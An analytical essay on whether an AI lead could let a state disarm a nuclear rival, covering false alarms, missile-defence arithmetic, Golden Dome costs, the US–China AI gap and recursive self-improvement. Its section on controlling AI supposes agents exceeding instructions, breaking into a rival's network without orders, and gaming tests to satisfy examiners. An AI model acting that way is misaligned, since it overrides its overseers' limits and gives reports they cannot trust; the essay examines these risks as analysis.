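Launch on warning carries the risk of acting on a false alarm like the one that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983. Erin Dumbacher argues that if he had judged it to be real, the Soviet leadership would have had reason to fire its most destructive weapons. Dnes.bg summarizes Dumbacher's *Foreign Affairs* analysis in *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*.

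Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree makes false alarms much rarer if the sensors' errors are independent. A sensor that gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000 will do so about once every 27 years. Two such sensors with independent errors would give false alarms on the same day about once every 270,000 years. But if one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, such as an intruder in the warning network, the two will agree on a false attack about once every 270 years.

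Dumbacher adds that a convincing AI-generated video might persuade a leader that an enemy was about to strike. The video would need to fool the leader only briefly, because launch on warning leaves just minutes to check whether it is real. Dumbacher wants people to stay in control of early warning until engineers can prevent AI systems from inventing patterns or facts.

A government that suspects interference may be unsure whether to believe its sensors. It could lose its silos by ignoring a real attack or start a nuclear war by responding to a false warning. The United States could accept the loss of its silos and still retaliate from its submarines. China has fewer submarines, so it has more reason to act on a doubtful warning.

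## Can missile defence stop the weapons that survive?

If even one submarine crew receives the order to retaliate, only missile defence can protect the attacker's cities. A defence that would be overwhelmed by a full arsenal might be able to stop the missiles that survive a disarming strike.

### Three chances to intercept a missile

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study co-chaired by Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, examines whether the United States could stop one missile or ten fired from North Korea, each of which would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. The study leaves out Russia and China, but ten missiles is close to the 12 that a single surviving Chinese submarine could fire.

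In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the missile's engines are still burning. The exhaust is easy to see, and the missile has not yet released its warheads or decoys, so one hit can stop them all. But it is hard to get an interceptor there in time, because the launch may be deep inside enemy territory or in the middle of an ocean.

The warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This midcourse phase leaves time for several interception attempts, and interceptors in Alaska and California can cover the whole country. But in a vacuum a balloon travels as fast as a warhead, so a missile can release many cheap balloon decoys that stay with the warhead. The warhead can also travel inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy.

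In the terminal phase, the last minute or less, air resistance slows the light decoys and exposes the warhead. By then an interceptor has to be very close to the target, so each battery protects only a small area. In April 2026 a congressional subcommittee asked General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, how many American cities the army's Patriot and THAAD batteries protect. "Today, none," he answered, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Costly Illusion of the Golden Dome*. A Patriot battery costs about $1.1 billion, covers a radius of 42 miles and is meant for shorter-range missiles.

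Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 80 to 90 per cent of the short-range rockets it engages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that this success rate is not evidence that a national shield would work. Intercontinental warheads travel about seven times as fast as those rockets, and Iron Dome operates inside the atmosphere, where light decoys don't work.

### What 44 interceptors could stop

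The United States has 44 interceptors for use against intercontinental missiles, all of them midcourse weapons. They hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024, or 55 per cent. If each interceptor hits with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a warhead gets past *s* of them is

(1 − p)ˢ.

If four interceptors each have a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead, the chance that all four miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent. The table applies this formula to 20 warheads that survive a first strike.

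| Defence against 20 warheads | Interceptors needed | Warheads expected to get through | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shots at each of 11, none at the rest | 44 | 9.5 | None |
| Two or three shots at each | 44 | 3.6 | 2% |
| Four shots at each | 80 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Eight shots at each | 160 | 0.03 | 97% |
| Four shots at each, and at ten decoys per warhead | 880 | 0.8 | 43% |

The usual assumption is that the defender fires four interceptors at each target, which would use up the present force after 11 targets. Firing fewer at each target would save more cities on average, but at least one warhead would almost certainly get through. Even with enough interceptors to fire four at each of the 20 warheads, the chance of stopping them all is less than 50%.

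Decoys weaken the defence most. If each of 20 warheads came with ten credible decoys, the defence would face 220 targets instead of 20. If the present force fired four interceptors at each of 11 targets chosen at random, it would engage one real warhead on average, and about 19 would get through.

All these figures hold only if each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. As the American Physical Society points out, firing more interceptors doesn't help if they share a design flaw or all mistake the same decoy for a warhead. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a problem that makes every interceptor miss. The chance of stopping all 20 warheads with eight shots each then falls from 97 to 87 per cent, and extra interceptors could not raise it above 90 per cent.

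The 55 per cent success rate is also uncertain, because twenty tests are statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 32 and 77 per cent. The chance of a warhead getting past four interceptors would then be anywhere between 0.3 and 21 per cent. The tests were also easier than a war would be. Only two used targets with intercontinental range, and as of 2021 none had included complex countermeasures. The Missile Defense Agency disputed the physicists' pessimism when their study first appeared, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). But the Pentagon's own testing office claims only that the system can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

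### Why a weakened force is easier to stop

In the earlier example of a rival with 600 warheads, a first strike and a disruption of command left 30 that could still be launched. At eight shots each, the leader would need 240 interceptors to face those 30 and 4,800 to face the original 600. At the current price of $70 million per interceptor, the smaller defence would cost about $17 billion and the larger one $336 billion. The smaller defence would also have a 95 per cent chance of stopping every warhead, compared with 36 per cent for the larger one.

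Pimpale therefore treats missile defence as a way to stop the weapons that the rest of a disarming strike misses. He thinks defence against an intact arsenal will probably remain implausible, but that a country with a large AI lead could stop a few dozen surviving missiles. These missiles would also be scattered and badly coordinated, and most could not attack the leading country's satellites first.

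But a weakened force can still use some of the best countermeasures. Its decoys would work as well as before. A single warhead exploding high above the atmosphere could disrupt the radars and heat sensors that interceptors depend on, opening a path for the next warhead. The surviving missiles may also arrive in the pattern hardest to defend against, since a submarine fires all its missiles from one place within minutes.

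AI might help most with telling warheads from decoys. Better software alone can't separate two objects that look identical to every sensor, so Pimpale proposes pushing each object with a laser pulse that vaporises a little of its surface. A balloon would change course, while a heavy warhead would barely move. This takes much less energy than destroying a missile. It is still only a proposal, and the Pentagon requested no money in its 2022 budget for a related programme to track and identify objects with lasers on drones.

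He also expects AI to cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million. He thinks hundreds of them, each carrying tens of small "kill vehicles", could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. So far the price has risen. The Pentagon estimates that 31 of the next American interceptors will cost $18 billion over the program's lifetime, or about $580 million each, including development.

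### Interceptors in orbit

Hitting missiles in the boost phase avoids the problem of decoys. To be close enough to any launch, the interceptors would have to be in space, where they circle the Earth and spend most of their time out of reach. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, call the number in orbit for each one within reach the absentee ratio. A simplified version is

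n = A / π[v(b − r)]²,

where *A* is the Earth's surface area, *v* is the interceptor's speed, *b* is how long the missile burns and *r* is the time needed to detect the launch and fire. The table uses a speed of 4 kilometres a second and a delay of 45 seconds.

| Missile | Burn time | Interceptor's reach | Interceptors in orbit for each one in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet SS-18, as supporters assumed in 1990 | 600 seconds | 2,220 km | 33 |
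| SS-18, from later data | Up to 264 seconds | 876 km | 210 |
| Russian Topol, solid fuel | 186 seconds | 564 km | 510 |
| Hypothetical fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 220 km | 3,350 |

The first two rows explain much of the present dispute. In 1983 President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete. Its most practical proposal was Brilliant Pebbles, which would have put thousands of small interceptors in orbit. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that it would be cost-effective, but they assumed the interceptors would have 600 seconds to reach each missile. That included the time the missile spent releasing its warheads, so an interceptor that arrived near the end would have been too late to stop most of the warheads. The Clinton administration cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993.

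Supporters of missile defence blame its slow progress more on politics than on physics. The Heritage Foundation (2024) argues that American missile defences never matured largely because a 1972 treaty with Moscow limited each side to a few interceptors at one site. But the United States left the treaty in 2002, and more than two decades later it has 44 interceptors of doubtful reliability. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) argues more convincingly that commercial space technology may have made orbital interceptors viable. Rockets are much cheaper now, but analysts cited in Albon (2025), *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, think the interceptors themselves account for most of the cost.

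The American Physical Society used a more realistic model, which allows for acceleration and requires an interceptor to be within reach of every missile at all times. It estimated how many interceptors the United States would need against North Korea.

| North Korean attack | Firing almost automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
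| One solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These numbers are based on interceptors that never miss and a defence that does not cover Alaska and some northern cities. The last row is the closest match for a surviving Chinese submarine, which would carry solid-fuel missiles. The orbits would also stay within 45 degrees of the equator, so they would not cover Russian submarines in the Arctic.

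AI could plausibly reduce the number of interceptors needed by speeding up the decision to fire. In the simplified formula, shortening the delay from 45 seconds to 15 cuts the number needed against the Topol from 510 to about 350. But nobody would have time to check what the computer was firing at, and Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch.

Grego has argued that a reliable shield against intercontinental missiles is a fantasy, according to *Hubble, bubble, toil, and trouble*, published by the campaign group Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space. Her study with the other physicists supports the narrower conclusion that the main problems will probably remain unsolved for at least 15 years. The study did not consider how AI might affect the pace of research, and Pimpale's case depends on AI speeding it up.

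### What each extra missile costs the defender

The cost-exchange ratio has always favoured the side with the missiles. Pimpale's illustration reverses it, with interceptors at $100,000 and missiles at $1 million, but he counts one interceptor per missile. If a defender fires *s* interceptors at each object, and each single-warhead missile releases *k* decoys, then the defender spends

s(1 + k)c / m

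for every dollar its rival spends, where *c* is the price of an interceptor and *m* the price of a missile. With four shots and no decoys, his prices give 40 cents per dollar. With ten decoys they give $4.40, and the advantage is back with the missiles. Two convincing decoys per missile are enough to tip the balance.

Accuracy could matter as much as price. One interceptor with a 95 per cent chance of hitting is about as likely to stop a warhead as four with a 55 per cent chance each, so raising accuracy from 55 to 95 per cent is worth about as much as cutting the price to a quarter. The small vehicle that steers into the warhead is one of the likelier places for AI to help, because it relies heavily on software and is cheaper to test than a whole rocket.

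For interceptors in orbit, the main cost problem is the absentee ratio, the number needed in orbit to keep one within range of a launch, rather than decoys. The American Physical Society estimated that a rival could add a missile for about $20 million and force the United States to spend around 1,000 times as much, though it acknowledged that cheaper launches could reduce this by a factor of ten or more. Pimpale is far more optimistic, estimating that 100,000 orbital interceptors would cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each including launch. At that price, if each extra solid-fuel missile required 1,600 more interceptors, the defender would spend $320 million to counter a $20 million missile, or 16 times as much.

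A successful first strike would also change this calculation. If it destroyed 90 per cent of the rival's missiles, only one in ten new missiles would survive, and the ratio would fall from 16 to 1.6, which a richer country could afford. The rival would respond by spending on the weapons most likely to survive, such as submarines, so the real ratio would be between 1.6 and 16.

His $20 billion figure assumes several optimistic prices, including $100 to launch a kilogram. Stein and colleagues put the commercial price in early 2026 at about $4,200, which would raise the launch bill from $10 billion to more than $400 billion. Satellites in such low orbits also last only about five years, so the owner would have to replace 20,000 interceptors a year.

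### Golden Dome in 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to design Golden Dome, a missile defence system including interceptors in space that could hit missiles in the boost phase. An official presentation described a layer of sensors in orbit and three more layers made up of interceptors, ground-based radars and lasers (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein*). The Pentagon has not published a detailed design, which is one reason cost estimates differ so much.

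| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's first figure, 2025 | $175 billion | The whole system |
| Pentagon, March 2026 | $185 billion | About the next ten years |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | Twenty years of a system based on Trump's order |

The budget office assumed 7,800 orbital interceptors, which account for more than 60 per cent of its cost estimate. They could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. A single Chinese submarine carries 12 missiles. The office also concluded that the system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Guetlein replied that the office "is not estimating what I'm building", according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*.

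The budget office's figures come to about $92 million over 20 years for each of the 7,800 places in orbit. If the owner has to replace the interceptors every five years, each one costs roughly $23 million, more than 100 times the price Pimpale expects AI to make possible. The two estimates are for different decades and technologies, but the gap between them shows how much of his argument depends on a fall in prices that has not begun.

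Guetlein himself has doubts about the orbital layer, and told Congress in April that the Pentagon would not produce it if it proved unaffordable. That month, 12 companies received $3.2 billion to develop and demonstrate designs for it. Without the orbital layer, Golden Dome would depend on midcourse and terminal interceptors, and the main obstacles would again be decoys and the small areas that terminal interceptors can defend.

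The schedule is also in doubt. Trump said in 2025 that the system would be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029 (Michigan Public, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). In August 2026 Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress prioritized its funding (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026).

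The stated aim has also become more modest. By October it was to defend against rogue attacks and decapitation (a strike meant to kill the national leadership), according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Trump's original order also promised to protect America's ability to retaliate. None of these aims requires the ability to disarm a rival. But Moscow and Beijing have to plan for what the same interceptors could do after an American first strike.

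### Weapons that avoid missile defence

A rival that expected its missiles to fail could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia's Poseidon torpedo would travel underwater, below every layer of Golden Dome. Russia is also developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could in theory approach from any direction. The American Physical Society mentions short-range missiles fired from ships near the American coast, which would leave very little time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds stealth bombers and smuggled weapons.

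Pimpale considers Poseidon the least credible of these threats. Nobody outside Russia has confirmed that it works, it can reach only coastal targets, and a first strike would probably destroy most of the submarines that carry it. He proposes protecting coastal cities with sonar and ordinary torpedoes. But Russia claims a top speed of 100 knots, which is faster than most torpedoes, so defenders would need to have theirs waiting in its path. Even at that speed, Poseidon would take nearly two days to cross 8,000 kilometres of ocean. The delay would do little to reassure a president who had ordered a disarming strike, since the city would still be lost.

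He also argues that existing defences can stop cruise missiles, most of which need a surviving aircraft or ship to launch them. The technology may be capable of this, but the United States has not put those defences around its cities, as Guetlein's answer to Congress shows. A leading state planning a disarming strike would have to pay for coastal sonar, city air defences and border searches as well as a missile shield. It would need them all ready at about the same time, because the rival could retaliate through any remaining gap.

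As a last resort, a state could threaten to explode, on its own territory, a bomb designed to spread as much radioactive fallout as possible. No interceptor could stop it. Pimpale thinks this might deter even a much stronger country. But most of the fallout would land near the explosion and kill the state's own people, so its rival might reasonably doubt that any government would go through with it.

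### What rivals could do while the shield goes up

Rivals would see a missile shield being built, and Pimpale estimates that a useful one would take three to five years even with advanced AI. The cheapest response available in that time would be to build more of the missiles and decoys a rival already had, since new types of missile can take a decade or more to develop. Keeping more submarines at sea would also help, especially if several could fire from the same area, because doubling the number of missiles launched together roughly doubles the number of interceptors needed in orbit.

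Faster-burning missiles would be a more effective countermeasure but would take longer to field. In the simplified formula, replacing a missile that burns for 186 seconds with one that burns for 100 makes the required constellation of interceptors more than six times as large. The Soviet Union was shortening its missiles' burn times in the 1980s in response to Reagan's programme. A rival could also attack the first interceptors as they reached orbit, before there were enough to provide a working defence, though that might start the war it was trying to prevent.

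Pimpale's reply that the side with better AI would adapt faster is more convincing for software than for hardware. The owner could send new software to an interceptor already in orbit but could not give it a faster engine. If the owner replaced a fifth of the constellation each year, switching every interceptor to a new design would take about five years, however quickly AI had produced the design.

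Missile defence also provokes rivals. The American Physical Society notes that its effect on the arms race is immediate, while it gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect. Vladimir Putin has presented Poseidon, Burevestnik, a manoeuvring glide weapon and a larger intercontinental missile as answers to American defences, and the Pentagon says China justifies its decoys and multiple warheads the same way. At the time, the United States' only national missile defence was its force of 44 interceptors, which it had built with North Korea in mind.

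## Would an AI lead be large, lasting and controllable enough?

Russia began work on new weapons partly in response to a force of 44 interceptors, so a country building something far more threatening should expect its rivals to react. An AI lead could end mutual vulnerability only if the leading country fielded its new capabilities before those reactions took effect and could control the AI it relied on.

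### The race between capability and countermeasure

Winter-Levy's comparison between the speed of AI progress and the speed of adaptation comes down to simple arithmetic. Let *f* be the time the leader takes to field a capability, *d* the rival's delay in noticing it and *a* the time the rival then needs to respond. If *f* and *d* both run from the day the leader starts work, a window of vulnerability opens when

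d + a > f,

and it lasts for d + a − f. The numbers of years in the table are illustrative.

| Case | f | d | a | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible build-up, such as a missile shield | 5 | 1 | 3 | None |
| The same build-up, if AI cuts the time to two years | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 years |
| Hidden gain in intelligence analysis | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 years |
| The same gain, with a further year of testing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 year |
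| The same gain, against a rival that began preparing a year earlier | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | None |

In the first case, the rival's extra missiles and decoys are ready a year before the leader's shield. The hidden gain is more dangerous, even though the rival can respond to it faster, because the rival's satellites have nothing to photograph. By the time the rival notices, the leader has been able to find the rival's launchers for a year. The Soviet navy was slow to respond to American submarine tracking, which shows that such periods of advantage can occur.

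The same calculation applies to Pimpale's estimate that building a disarming capability would take two to five years. If a rival took four years to notice and respond, a two-year build would leave a two-year window, and a five-year build would leave none. His range is therefore too wide to show whether a window would open.

A disarming strike also needs several temporary advantages to overlap. In the table, the hidden gain exposes the rival's launchers between six months and two and a half years after the leader starts. If the leader began a five-year missile shield on the same day, the launchers would be hidden again two and a half years before the shield was finished. The leader could delay the intelligence work so that both were ready together, but the rival would notice the shield after a year and have four years to hide its launchers better.

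The last row has a negative delay because the rival doesn't wait for evidence before building its tunnels and decoys. It finishes them on the day the leader starts work.

### The American lead in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

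That comparison covers models only up to December 2025, but newer estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months, and the writer Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026). Later that month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months as Washington makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips and learn from American models.

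The gap is smaller for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. Nuclear states without a strong AI industry could use these models. Pimpale expects Russia to depend on open models several years behind the frontier, but the best open models are now much closer than that. However, developers might stop releasing their best models, and an army would take a serious risk by relying on another country's AI.

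*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, says that the performance gap between Chinese and American models has shrunk to about 3 per cent. A gap that small can still represent months of progress. On Epoch's index, for example, the four-month gap between open and closed models is 8 points, or about 5 per cent of the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

China keeps up partly by learning from better models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones. (Wang puts America's advantage at about seven times, but he compares the two countries rather than their top labs.) A 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks Chinese labs make up half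 of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see the code a model writes and many of the steps it took. A Chinese lab can train on those without seeing the reasoning.

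A government seeking a strategic monopoly could go further and keep its best models secret. Its companies would lose revenue, but its rivals would have much less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American labs at all. Even that lead is shorter than the two years in Pimpale's fastest case.

More chips would not easily extend the lead, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last. If an advantage of 16 times is worth 13 months and the same relationship continues, a two-year lead requires an advantage of

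16^(24/13) ≈ 167 times,

and a five-year lead requires one of about 360,000 times. A country could hardly get that far ahead by buying chips. It would need some way to make its research much faster than its rival's.

### Why a lead in models is not a lead in weapons

A model's release date is when customers could first use it. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Even with this adjustment, the lead doesn't measure when armed forces began using a model or whether it was useful to them. China could be seven months behind in models and still field a new weapon first if its factories and armed forces moved faster than America's.

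The AI gap lengthens a window only if the rival needs equally good AI to respond, which it doesn't if netting and tunnels are enough. Suppose the rival does need it, gets it seven months after the leader, and then takes a year to build countermeasures. The rival is then ready 19 months after the leader gets the AI. If the leader takes six months to build its capability, the window lasts 13 months, but if it takes five years, there is no window.

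In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead over China would be enough. She infers from American policy that the implicit answer is the larger the better. She also thinks people confuse the gap in models with other supposed Chinese advantages, many of which matter little to frontier AI. For nuclear deterrence, how many months of lead would be enough may depend on the task. The same lead could be ample for analysing satellite pictures but far too short for putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit.

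### How automated research could widen the gap

A small lead might be enough if AI could make it grow. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. If the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think the first country to do this might keep its advantage for years or even indefinitely.

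Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains why an AI that improves itself might become far more capable. Algorithms and chip production could both still improve by many orders of magnitude, and each improvement would help the AI find the next. Delaney also stresses that supremacy would depend on the gap in capabilities, so reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself give it to the United States.

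Suppose the leader starts a recursion that speeds up its progress tenfold, seven months before its rival does the same. In those seven months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 70 months at the old pace, so its lead grows from seven months' work to nearly six years' work. But once the rival starts its own recursion, it also moves ten times faster, so it still reaches each level of ability seven months after the leader did.

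A huge advantage lasting seven months could be very dangerous if software alone were enough to disarm a rival, but seven months would be too short to build a missile shield. The time gap would grow only if something stopped the rival from following the same path. A chip shortage might do this, or, as Delaney suggests, the leader might use its better AI to interfere with the rival's research.

### The evidence of 2026

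Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition for this is

r × e × c > 1.

Here *r* is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, *e* is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and *c* is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They put *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They put *c* at about 6.5. The condition then holds if *e* is above about 0.15, so one more point on Epoch's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

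Their estimate of the actual figure is about 9 per cent. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower, studies had not clearly shown any benefit at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 per cent a point. To meet the condition, the gain would have had to be about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and they conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

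This is reassuring about the recent past but less so about the next few years, because the figure is an average and the return may be rising. If the first 12 of those points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, each early point raised productivity by 6 per cent and each recent one by 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is increasing. They describe their calculation as very rough, partly because the companies have not published much of the data it needs.

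The companies' other measurements have also risen. Anthropic reported that each of its engineers was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

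These are companies' reports about their own products, and they are hard to interpret. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and a hundredfold increase may have started from almost nothing. Technical workers in a separate survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff.

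Several things could stop the feedback from strengthening. Even a large number of AI researchers would need computing power for experiments. They may also find the easy improvements first, or run short of good data. Local opposition can slow data centre construction, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Forecasts of AI progress differ partly because they cover different outcomes. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 8 per cent. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These estimates can all be reasonable, because an AI could take over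 all AI research without making it much faster.

Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to begin in fields where AI can easily check its own work, such as software and mathematics. That would favour cyber operations over submarine hunting, because an AI can test a program by running it but has no way to confirm that it has found every Chinese submarine.

### From a better model to a fielded weapon

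Suppose a weapons programme would take ten years without AI, with five spent on design and paperwork and five on building factories, testing and training crews. If AI made the design and paperwork ten times faster, the programme would take five and a half years. If AI made them instantaneous, it would still take five. Those five years of building, testing and training are the visible build-up in the table, for which there was no window.

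Money and politics can add further delays, as the doubts over Golden Dome's funding show. Even if an AI could have designed a better interceptor in a day, Congress would not have approved the money any sooner.

Software doesn't require new factories, but the armed forces still need time to test and adopt it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says that testing a new technology and rewriting military doctrine generally take much longer than the breakthrough. For instance, an air force could test a tracking system on its own trucks, but it would have to judge how well the results applied to a foreign army using unfamiliar decoys. In the table, one more year of testing halves the window. A government could skip the tests, but it would have less reason to believe that the strike would work.

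Spies could also shorten the window. Delaney doubts that American AI projects are secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress. If China learned of the hidden gain in the table after six months instead of 18, the window would shrink from two years to one. But China could know what an AI system can do without foreseeing how an army will use it. Delaney also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence, so they might have accurate information and still not act on it.

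A rival might also steal the model, but it would need chips to run it. A rival with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could run one copy for every 16 the leader runs. That might be enough to search its own nuclear networks for the flaws the leader's AI would find, but not to keep up with the leader's research.

Better secrecy would make both kinds of theft harder. Pimpale thinks the leading labs are so evenly matched largely because researchers often change employers and take what they know with them. A government that treated AI as a military secret could restrict this. Its rivals might then turn to sabotage to close the gap.

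### Who controls the AI

Even a large and lasting lead would not give a state a strategic monopoly if the state couldn't control its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if people started an intelligence recursion at full speed, losing control of it would be "highly likely and the default". They base this judgement on two problems. They argue that present safeguards are unreliable and that nobody can safely rehearse the later stages.

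They also worry that a government afraid of falling behind might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more. Before the first nuclear test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, so a 10 per cent risk would be about 33,000 times his limit.

Control can also fail without a superintelligence. In AISI's simulations, an AI agent went beyond its instructions, and a real agent that did so might go unnoticed for some time.

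Suppose military AI agents broke into a rival's command network without orders, and their own government took a week to find out, which is a long time in a nuclear crisis. Until then, the government might deny the intrusion in good faith, and the rival would have little reason to believe the denial.

An agent might also learn to score well in its tests instead of doing the job well. If a government used such an agent to plan a disarming strike, the agent might produce a list of launchers that satisfied its examiners, whether or not the list was complete. Nobody could check the list fully before the strike, and the target state could retaliate with any launchers it left out.

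The number of agents also matters. If each of 10,000 copies had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding its instructions in a given month, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did so. This assumes the copies act independently. If they could communicate, one copy's misbehaviour might spread to many others.

Governments may still be able to control advanced AI. They could isolate their agents more strictly, and some military uses are much easier to control than others. A program that only picks out trucks in satellite pictures can make mistakes, but it can't break into a rival's network. Loss of control is therefore a greater obstacle to a monopoly based on superintelligence than to a hidden gain in image analysis.

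Making an AI system safer takes time, which may reduce the leader's advantage. Qian quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. ChinaTalk thinks slowing down would reduce the lead less than that, since Chinese labs learn so much from American models. If American labs held each new model back for another six months of safety tests, Chinese labs would wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the lead might hardly change. Limiting American labs' computing power would reduce the lead more, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect the lead to disappear.

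## Would a leader use the advantage, and what would it win?

Suppose an AI lead lasts long enough, and a president receives an AI system's assessment that the country can now destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. The president would still have to decide whether to believe the assessment and whether the victory would be worth having.

### Confidence without a test

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's report, given with 100 per cent certainty, of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Acting on it would mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons without being able to test the attack first.

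Armed forces can test parts of such a strike. They can fire missiles on a range and practise following their own submarines. But a clean record proves less than it seems to. If a system succeeds in *n* independent trials and never fails, the highest failure rate that fits this record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A system that succeeds in all 30 trials could still have a failure rate of almost 10 per cent. Showing that a whole strike fails less than once in 100 attempts would take about 300 successful strikes, and no country has ever carried one out.

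Simulations would repeat any mistakes in the AI's estimates of the rival's forces. The president could also ask how often the AI had been right when it reported 99 per cent confidence. But that record would cover only questions whose answers people could check, which wouldn't include the position of a submarine that only the AI had reported.

How sure the president has to be depends on the stakes. If success brings a gain of *G*, failure brings a loss of *L* and doing nothing brings neither, a strike is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds

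L / (L + G).

If failure would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, an attack is worth the risk only when its chance of success is above 99 per cent. The ratio could easily be that high against a rival that was not about to attack. In the letters that Lantis and colleagues published, Wirtz writes that officials would need "nerves of steel or brains of lead" to attack on the assumption that everything would work.

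### Five cities lost or 295 saved

A strike might also succeed only in part. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, imagines one that destroys 295 of a rival's 300 weapons. If each of the remaining five destroys a city, believers in the nuclear revolution would say the leader should never have attacked, while supporters of damage limitation would point to the 295 weapons that did not land.

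Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, argue that the two sides are answering different questions. In peacetime, a leader compares striking with not striking, so the loss of all five cities counts against striking. In a severe crisis, a leader who expects to be attacked compares certain but weakened retaliation with a possible full attack. Under the earlier rule for striking first, *q* > *F*/*S*, how likely that attack has to be depends on how much of the total harm the first five weapons do.

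| How harm adds up | Chance of being attacked above which striking first costs less |
|---|---|
| Every weapon does the same harm | 1.7% |
| Harm grows with the square root of the number of weapons | 13% |
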